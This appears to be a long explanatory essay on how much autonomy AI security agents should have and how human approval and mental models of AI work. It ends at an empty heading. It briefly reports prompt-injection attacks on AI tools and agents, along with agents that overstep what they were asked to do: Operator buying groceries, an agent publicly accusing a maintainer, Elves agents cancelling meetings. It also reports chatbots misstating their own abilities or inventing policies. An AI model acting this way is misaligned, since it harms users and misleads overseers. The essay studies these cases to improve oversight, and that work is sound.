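The exercise did not settle how much autonomy to allow. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Officers began work on a "risk continuum" to set out when agents could act alone. In August, AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reported Pugh's plans for Project Griffin, in which detection agents would respond with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". The Army was about to ask companies for proposals.

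### Why speed alone is not enough

A fast attack makes it pointless to ask the analyst, but it doesn't automatically justify a drastic response. Suppose an intruder could do all $100,000 of damage in one minute. No analyst would answer in time, and the agent should isolate the ordinary server at once, as before. But on the critical server, 0.8 is still below the action threshold, because neither the cost of a mistaken isolation nor the total damage from a break-in has changed. In a war the total damage might well be greater, which would lower the threshold, but that claim needs separate support.

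Other defensive work leaves more time. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that attackers linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of somebody publishing a working demonstration. That is too fast for a company that installs updates once a month, but a ten-minute check of an urgent update would use less than 1% of the day. For a company with thousands of machines, the problem is how many it can update in a day. CSET recommends concentrating research on areas where autonomy helps most, and notes that autonomy isn't needed where speed is not the limiting factor or where existing defenses work.

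The premise about reliability is the weakest of the three. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman et al., 2026), a review from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, reports that most autonomous defense agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks. They are good at quick tactical choices, such as selecting a containment action or adjusting a firewall under time pressure, but they struggle with tasks that require context and with networks unlike those in training. A company's network always differs somewhat from the simulation, and attackers have a strong incentive to increase the difference.

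Attackers can also target the agent itself. CrowdStrike found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Intruders can write some of the text in the logs an agent reads, so a good record against ordinary faults is poor evidence of how the agent will behave when somebody is trying to mislead it. People also get worse under attack, so the fair comparison is with an exhausted analyst who has 40 alerts open, and even an unreliable agent could do better than that analyst.

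### When automatic action saves lives

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the earlier example of narrow authority, is probably the best case for letting a machine act quickly. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 US Air Force F-16s that flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the system, but their counts are still more convincing than most claims of this kind, because an aircraft heading into a hillside with an unresponsive pilot is unlikely to survive otherwise.

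All three premises hold here. Lockheed Martin explains that hard maneuvers can make a pilot lose consciousness or all sense of direction, and a pilot in that state can't respond at all. A delay of a few seconds destroys the aircraft and often kills the pilot, while an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. The task also stays much the same from one flight to the next, since mountains don't move or change their appearance.

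The designers also limited how much the system can interfere with the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground, which leaves the pilot free to fly low on purpose. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged its missile defense in the 2003 Iraq war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In an Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley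 (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the first shootdown happened. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

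The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves after the computer mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. They had about one minute to decide and little information of their own with which to catch the mistake. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If it had been a real anti-radiation missile, though, waiting might have killed them.

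Conditions in Iraq also differed from those Patriot's designers had prepared for. According to the Defense Science Board, the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Even a classifier that mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong.

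The actual engagements were right 82% of the time, slightly above the 80% threshold at which the security agent should isolate an ordinary server. That accuracy is far too low for an irreversible action that kills people. Hawley adds that earlier tests had revealed the classification problems, but the operators' training did not include this information. He and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control.

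### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, an automated trading system at the US brokerage Knight Capital malfunctioned. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, and the server without the new code still had that function. Years earlier, engineers had moved the part that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' original ones.

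Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions of around $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The software could repeat a mistake faster than anyone could diagnose it, although it was not an AI system and made no difficult judgments.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but its designers hadn't intended them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on people to stop the trading, and the main risk monitor they had to watch didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. If an action is too fast for a person to approve, it is usually too fast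 for a person to halt, so any system that acts at machine speed needs an automatic stop that works at the same speed.

### Asking with a time limit

So far the agent has had to either act at once or wait for as long as the analyst takes. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a more flexible method after some embarrassing experiences with Electric Elves, a system of software agents that assisted researchers at the University of Southern California. Each researcher's agent could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its owner to give a talk.

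An early version learned from its users' past choices when to act and when to ask. If a user didn't answer within a fixed time, it acted anyway. One agent canceled a meeting with a division director. Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting after its time limit ran out, and a third volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the annoyance to the other attendees.

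The researchers replaced the single decision to act or ask with a planned sequence of steps, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. An agent might ask its user, wait a set time and then decide for itself. It might also gain time by changing the situation, for example by postponing the meeting 15 minutes, and then ask again. To choose a sequence, the agent weighs how likely the user is to answer by a given time, how good the user's decision would be compared with its own, and how much the wait would harm everybody involved. The researchers report that agents using this method did not repeat the serious mistakes of the early version.

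The simplest sequence is to ask, wait and then act. Let *q* be the probability that the answer arrives within the time limit. If the person always answers correctly, the expected cost is

*q* × (cost of waiting for the answer) + (1 − *q*) × (cost of waiting until the limit + expected cost of acting alone)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the analyst is at her desk and answers after one minute, and a 30% chance that she is away for half an hour. For the ordinary server, isolating at once has an expected cost of $4,000. Waiting for her answer however long it takes has an expected cost of $15,520, almost all of it from the times when she is away. If the agent asks, waits one minute and isolates the server if it has heard nothing, the expected cost is $2,800 (0.7 × $1,600 + 0.3 × $5,600). This costs less because the agent usually gets her answer and never waits more than a minute for it.

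A time limit is dangerous if the agent treats silence as permission. An analyst who doesn't answer because they went to get coffee has given the agent no new evidence of a break-in, so the probability is still 0.8. Isolating the critical server would be as bad a choice after the deadline as before it. Electric Elves canceled the research meeting because its time limit forced the agent to choose when it had no good option.

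### Holding actions

In a security emergency, the agent can buy time with a holding action, a limited and reversible step that reduces harm while a person decides. Instead of isolating the critical server, it could restrict the server's traffic, for example by blocking large transfers to unfamiliar addresses while customers continue to place orders. Suppose that this stops 80% of the damage from a real break-in and costs $50,000 if there is no break-in, because it also blocks some legitimate work. The expected cost is

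0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $26,000

This is much less than the $80,000 for leaving the server connected or the $120,000 for isolating it. The agent also doesn't need to be very sure, because with these costs and nobody available to ask, restricting traffic is the cheapest of the three choices at any probability between about 0.38 and 0.96.

A holding action is even more useful when the agent also contacts the analyst. The table shows the expected cost for the critical server at different waiting times, assuming her answer is correct and that a mistaken restriction costs the full $50,000 even if she lifts it early.

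| Agent's choice | Answer after 5 minutes | Answer after 10 minutes | Answer after 30 minutes | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and leave the server connected | $8,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |
| Ask and restrict traffic meanwhile | $11,600 | $13,200 | $19,600 | $26,000 |

If the analyst will answer within about eight minutes, the agent should just ask. For longer waits, it should restrict traffic first, which cuts the expected cost of each extra minute from $1,600 to $320. The agent rarely knows how long she will take, which is another reason to restrict traffic first. If she answers in five minutes, doing so costs $3,600 more than just asking, but if she never answers, it saves $54,000.

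Some situations have no good holding action. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, with no option in between. A holding action can also become permanent by accident if everyone assumes that somebody else will lift it. Each of the 50 postponements by the Electric Elves agent was small and easy to reverse, but together they wasted a lot of other people's time. A company can reduce this problem by setting an end time for each restriction and requiring a person to renew it.

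### Limits set in advance

A person who is too slow to approve each action may still have time to approve a type of action beforehand. With a pre-authorized limit, the company might let the agent isolate ordinary servers on its own and restrict traffic on critical ones for up to 30 minutes, but leave the decision to isolate a critical server to the analyst. The Army's risk continuum could work similarly, with a commander switching between wartime and peacetime limits. The commander can take an hour to make that decision even if the attacks take seconds.

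Knight's experience suggests that the limit should cover the total effect of the agent's actions as well as each action, because every order the faulty server sent may have looked normal. It also suggests that the software should stop automatically when it reaches the limit.

A serious objection to automatic responses is that an attacker can provoke them. An intruder who learns which signs make the agent isolate a server can fake them to make the company shut down its own business. In the example, mistakenly isolating the critical server does $600,000 of harm, six times as much as the break-in, so a saboteur would prefer to cause a false alarm. The agent's probability estimate offers little protection, because an estimate of 0.9 is unreliable if an attacker can forge the evidence behind it.

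Provocation also works against holding actions, though less well. Twelve fake alerts that each cause a $50,000 restriction would do as much harm as one mistaken isolation. A cap on the number of responses limits this damage but lets the attacker use up the agent's allowance with fake alerts and then break in somewhere else.

To defend against forged alerts, the agent should need evidence from two sources that the same intruder is unlikely to control, such as the server's own logs and a separate record of network traffic, before it does anything disruptive. Returning every decision to people wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker who can forge alerts can also overwhelm the analyst with them. An agent that reaches its cap should also call the analyst immediately, since an unusual number of responses means either that a large attack is under way or that somebody is manipulating the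 agent.

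## The user's mental model of the agent

When the security agent calls the analyst about a suspected break-in, she has to decide whether to believe it. If she knows the agent often mistakes maintenance for an attack, she will check the maintenance schedule before approving anything. If she doesn't, she may approve a needless isolation or spend half an hour looking in the wrong place.

### What the user needs to predict

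The user's mental model of the agent is their working idea of what it can do, when it fails and what it will do next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models as simplified representations of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions. The analyst can't remember every alert the agent has handled, so she relies on a few rules of thumb, such as "it's bad with maintenance".

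Trust is the willingness to rely on the agent, and it can be high even when the user's mental model is poor. The Patriot crews in Iraq had learned in training to trust their system, but they had not learned that it had a history of misclassifying aircraft. Conversely, an analyst who understands the agent well may still refuse to rely on it for the critical server, where a mistaken isolation costs $600,000.

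With good situation awareness, the analyst knows that the agent isolated a server four minutes ago and is examining two others. Her mental model of the agent lets her predict what it will do if another alert arrives. She can have either without the other. For example, she may know how the agent usually behaves but have missed its last message.

A mental model also differs from technical knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) separates knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs. An engineer may know how developers trained the security agent but not which alerts it will get wrong, while an analyst who knows nothing about machine learning may have learned which ones those are after a month of night shifts. The analyst's knowledge is more useful for deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

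### The error boundary

The error boundary is the line between the cases an AI system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues define it for a system *h* that receives a case *x* and recommends an action *h*(*x*). The error boundary is then a function *f* that marks each recommendation as correct or incorrect:

*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}

The simplest mental model is a similar function, *m*, which marks the cases where the user expects the system to be right:

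*m*: *x′* → {true, false}

Here *x′* stands for the features of the case that the user can see, which may differ from those available to the system. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient isn't taking his medication when the patient's electronic records don't mention it.

The team does worse wherever the two functions differ. If the user expects the system to be right and it is wrong, she accepts a mistake. If she expects it to be wrong and it is right, she overrides good advice or wastes time checking it.

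The formula fits a classifier better than an agent. During a long investigation, the security agent might identify the intruder correctly and then choose a bad remedy, so a single "true" or "false" would leave out much of what happened. An agent built on a language model may also handle the same request differently on two occasions. The user can then learn only how often it fails at that kind of request, so the user's mental model needs to consist of probabilities.

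### Learning where an AI system fails

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Players inspected objects on an assembly line with help from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer on whether it was defective, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting makes money on average only if Marvin's chance of being right is above 80%. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so players could not become good at spotting defects and could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

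Players scored higher when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fit two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

Players also did better when Marvin's errors were more consistent. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the problem group but wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. Players found this harder, but the share who made the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside it, that share stayed close to half.

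One player's choices show how slowly a correct model can form. Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player learned to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. She realized that color was irrelevant only after several more mistakes.

These experiments are better evidence about which error boundaries are easier to learn than about how well people learn them. Players got feedback after every object, whereas an analyst rarely gets feedback after an alert. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who had tried and failed.

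A good mental model can also help people prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game with AI systems that had deliberate faults. One fault made the AI stop attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could prevent the failure by using their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team than a complex and more capable one.

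### When an update makes the team worse

Even an accurate mental model can go out of date when developers update the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the same game. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, a Marvin that had failed on all blue squares now failed only on small ones. These players' scores improved. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. They did worse than players who kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn where Marvin failed.

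The same thing could happen with the security agent. Suppose it classifies 100 alerts on ordinary servers as break-ins and recommends isolating the server each time. The old version is wrong about ten of them, all from servers under maintenance. The analyst knows this, so she investigates those ten herself and approves the rest. The new version handles maintenance correctly but mistakes nightly backups for data theft in five other cases. A mistaken isolation costs $20,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the analyst is always right when she investigates, and that her time and the delay cost nothing.

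| | Old version | New version, before she learns | New version, after she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Alerts she investigates | 10 (maintenance) | 10 (maintenance) | 5 (backups) |
| Mistaken isolations | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost with the analyst | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cost if the agent acts alone | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The update halves the losses of an agent that acts alone, but it costs the team $100,000 until the analyst notices the new pattern. During that time her approval catches none of the agent's errors, because she investigates only the alerts that the agent now gets right. A company therefore can't tell whether an update is an improvement without considering how much autonomy the agent has.

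Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the score is 85/90, or about 0.94, which seems high even though the five new errors cause all the harm. Real classifiers can score much lower. For each of three tasks (predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital), the researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second classifier performed better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few updates involve 25 times as much data, so ordinary ones may be less disruptive.

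Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training:

*L_c* = *L* + *λ_c* × *D*

*L* is the usual measure of error, *D* counts the new version's errors only on cases the old version got right, and *λ_c* sets how much those errors matter. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance substantially. The longer version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports that the method allowed this trade-off across different datasets.

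A company that buys its agent from somebody else usually can't retrain it, but it can run the old and new versions on past alerts and tell its analysts which new mistakes to expect. A one-sentence warning about nightly backups could have saved the company $100,000. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases.

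### Whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate

Accuracy can be a poor guide even without an update. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees an AI system's recommendation and its confidence, *p*, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem herself. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs *β*. Solving the problem takes effort worth *λ*, and she gets it right with probability *a*. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

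*p* − (1 − *p*)*β* ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and solving the task by hand loses 0.5, a user who never makes mistakes should accept the system's recommendation whenever its confidence is at least 0.75. Below that she ignores the recommendation, so it doesn't matter whether it was right. A developer could therefore raise the system's accuracy while making it less useful, by improving it on cases she would solve anyway and making it slightly worse on cases where she relies on it.

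The argument is sound, but the experiments give it only limited support. The researchers trained classifiers to maximize the team's expected payoff instead of accuracy, and calculated that payoff from the classifier's own probabilities. On artificial data designed to illustrate the argument, one classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the actual payoff, based on its right and wrong answers, rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case. On all four real datasets, the expected payoff usually rose but the actual payoff fell.

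On two of those datasets, one about credit and one about reoffending, both payoffs were 0.5, the same as the team would earn if the person solved every case herself. The retrained classifiers' confidence had apparently fallen too low for her ever to rely on them. The researchers also searched exhaustively for better classifiers on simplified versions of the data, but on the real datasets the largest gain was below 0.01. No people took part, and the researchers assumed a perfectly rational user who treats the system's confidence as accurate.

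### How well people judge real systems

People often have only a vague idea of where an AI system fails. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. A simulated assistant gave the players recommendations that were right 75% of the time. For some players, it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. For others, 90% of its errors were on one type, either stalled or flowing.

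Each player worked with the assistant on 40 videos with feedback and then 40 without. Afterwards, 72% disagreed that they knew what types of errors it made, or were unsure. Most players (62%) thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, whichever version they had used. Of the 33 who answered this question after using a lopsided version, only nine correctly identified where most of the errors were. Each had seen just ten errors with feedback, but nine were of the same kind.

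The assistant still helped the players, raising their average accuracy from 66% to 73%, slightly below what they would have achieved by always following its advice. Players of medium skill improved most, from 70% to 80%, with the version that wrongly reported stalls, probably because they were already good at recognizing flowing vessels and could reject its mistakes. That group had only eight people, but the result suggests that a user can sometimes manage without a good mental model of the agent if she would notice its mistakes anyway.

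Telling people how an agent fails had mixed results in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025). The 80 participants played managers in a disaster-relief team, deciding where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two AI agents, each right half the time, suggested locations and summarized data on flooding and no-go areas. For half the participants, the agents' summaries could conflict. The researchers explained to some participants in each half how the agents processed information and where their errors came from.

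When the agents conflicted, participants with this explanation decided faster and reported less mental effort, but on average they made worse decisions than those without it. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation created an "illusion of understanding", while participants without it noticed the conflict and checked the information more carefully. Participants with the explanation improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task, while the others improved by a statistically insignificant 0.6. But each estimate had a margin of 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When the agents agreed, the explanation saved time but made little difference to decision quality.

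The controlled experiments above used simple systems with errors that the researchers had designed. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect human-AI teams. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that language models pose an additional difficulty because they can give users false information about themselves. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Cursor's support agent, which signed its messages "Sam", blamed a login bug on a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took this for an official statement from a company representative, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. An agent's unchecked description of its own abilities is therefore a poor basis for a user's mental model.

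### What the user believes she delegated

A poor mental model of the agent can lead a user to give it work it does badly, or keep work it does better than she does. In the Stall Catchers study, six players said they had ignored the assistant, and four of them became less accurate. The security analyst would make a similar mistake if she gave the agent every maintenance alert and spent her evening on routine alerts.

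A user may also choose a suitable task and still be surprised by what the agent treats as part of it. This is one of 12 kinds of failure in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy, which is based on 695 incidents and groups failures by when they occur.

| When the failure occurs | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| While the agent is working | Unclear role; unclear source of information; limited visibility; insufficient control; boundary violation |
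| When something has gone wrong | Undetected error; no chance to intervene in time; failed intervention or handoff; no effective repair |
| Over repeated use | Drifting behavior; authority that spreads beyond its original purpose; unhealthy dependency |

A boundary violation occurs when an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. Wang and colleagues found 261 boundary violations, more than any other failure that occurs while the agent is working. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. He expected "find" to mean a list of options. Knowing how often Operator makes mistakes when buying groceries wouldn't have helped him, because the purchase went smoothly.

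Another agent, built on the software OpenClaw, submitted code to a project. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it. The agent then looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Its task was to contribute code, and few users would have thought to tell it not to attack anyone's reputation.

Lower autonomy doesn't eliminate this problem. In 170 of the 261 boundary violations, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. A student of Asian descent asked the image tool Playground AI to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Boundary violations appear in about 38% of both low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents, though counts of reported incidents can't show that the risk is the same at both levels. The student could reject her picture, unlike the journalist,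 who learned about the eggs after he had paid for them.

The security agent could easily cause the same kind of surprise. If the analyst asks it to "deal with" a suspicious login on the payroll server, she may expect an investigation and a report. The agent might instead reset the password of everyone who used the server that day, which its credentials allow. The company could avoid this by listing the actions each type of request includes, or by having the agent state its planned changes before it starts.

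### Whether poor understanding calls for less autonomy

When a user doesn't understand an agent, giving it less autonomy makes sense if the user takes over the work. An analyst who investigates a server herself doesn't need to predict what the agent would do. But companies often reduce autonomy by adding approvals instead, and then the analyst has to judge whether each request is a mistake. She may not be able to do that if she can't predict where the agent fails.

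Suppose a new analyst has to approve or reject the old version's 100 recommendations and doesn't know about its trouble with maintenance. If she approves all of them, the company loses $200,000 to mistaken isolations, the same as if the agent didn't need approval. Investigating each one for ten minutes would take almost 17 hours. Investigating a random half would take more than eight hours and catch about five of the ten mistakes.

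Narrowing the agent's scope would work better. The company could stop the agent from isolating any machine on the maintenance schedule and send alerts about those machines to the analyst. She would spend 100 minutes on ten alerts, and the agent could isolate the other 90 servers without asking. The agent would have more autonomy within its narrower scope, and the analyst wouldn't need to know why the rule exists.

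Somebody still has to find the pattern before writing the rule, but a team that can test the agent on a year of old alerts can do this more realistically than one analyst at three in the morning. If the errors follow no pattern, the company can't write such a rule. It can still limit the harm, for example by letting the agent restrict traffic but not isolate servers. To do this, the company has to estimate how much harm each action could do, but it doesn't need to know when the agent will fail.

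Approvals have advantages too. They let the user learn from each case if she finds out afterwards whether the agent was right, and a company might reasonably use them for an agent's first few months. They also work well when the user can recognize a mistake immediately. The journalist knew he hadn't asked anybody to buy eggs, so he would almost certainly have rejected a request to approve the purchase. But an analyst who is asked to approve isolating a server may not know enough about the server to tell whether the request is a mistake.

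## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's actions, so that a mistake does harm only if that person misses it. If 20% of the security agent's proposals to isolate a server are wrong and the analyst catches 90% of those, 2% of its proposals lead to a needless outage.

She can catch that many only if she sees the relevant facts, can recognize an error, pays attention to each request and is free to refuse it. If any of these is missing, her approvals will look the same in the records but protect the company much less.

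### What the reviewer can see

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file named report.csv, and the agent later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

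They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
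| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed screens. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Their volunteers also probably did better than people would at work, because half the requests were unsafe and looking for problems was their only task.

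Most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, 31 of which involved approval requests that didn't make the command's effect clear. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

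### Automation bias

A reviewer who has all the facts may still read them differently once she knows what the agent recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without giving other evidence enough weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

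A better AI system can make people less careful. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in the same paper, recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated resumes less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The paper also cites evidence that people discount correct AI advice, so simply telling analysts to be more skeptical could replace missed errors with wrongly rejected advice.

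This bias doesn't depend on tiredness. A well-rested analyst with only one alert to handle may still read an ambiguous login as hostile because the agent has already called it a break-in.

### Whether a person improves on the AI

Automation bias would matter less if people still improved the final decision on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an analyst does when she approves a proposal.

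People and AI working together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

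The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one experiment, an AI system was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, which was still below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the analyst's approval is most useful for alerts she understands better than the agent does, and will become less useful as the agent improves.

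*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates an earlier analysis by the same researchers. It covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people and AI together again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. It suggests that the problem is not disappearing, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

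Average accuracy can also hide what a company cares about most. Suppose the analyst wrongly stops the agent from isolating two ordinary servers during real break-ins, which costs $200,000 in total, and rightly stops it from isolating the critical server once, which saves $600,000. She has made the team less accurate but saved the company a net $400,000.

### Losing track of events

A reviewer can also miss a mistake because she has lost situation awareness, meaning she no longer knows what is going on. If the agent has been handling alerts for three hours without her, she may not know which servers are already offline when it asks to isolate another. Unlike automation bias, losing situation awareness can leave her unable to judge a request even if she distrusts the agent.

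In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved results while it worked but worsened them when it failed and people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information, though only six experiments covered that step. An agent that asks the analyst to approve an action has already chosen it, so approvals involve this kind of automation.

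The meta-analysis has clear weaknesses. Few of its experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could only rank the conditions within each one, and most participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the simulator study had not properly tested their claim. An experienced analyst on a large network is probably more like the plant operators than the students, so the size of the effect for her is uncertain.

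The National Academies accept the lumberjack effect in their 2022 review and add what they call the automation conundrum, which is that the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they would need to take over. One reason is that companies automate tasks so that people can do other work, which draws their attention away from the system. Clearer displays help only when people are looking at them. The committee concludes that intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

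### Approval fatigue

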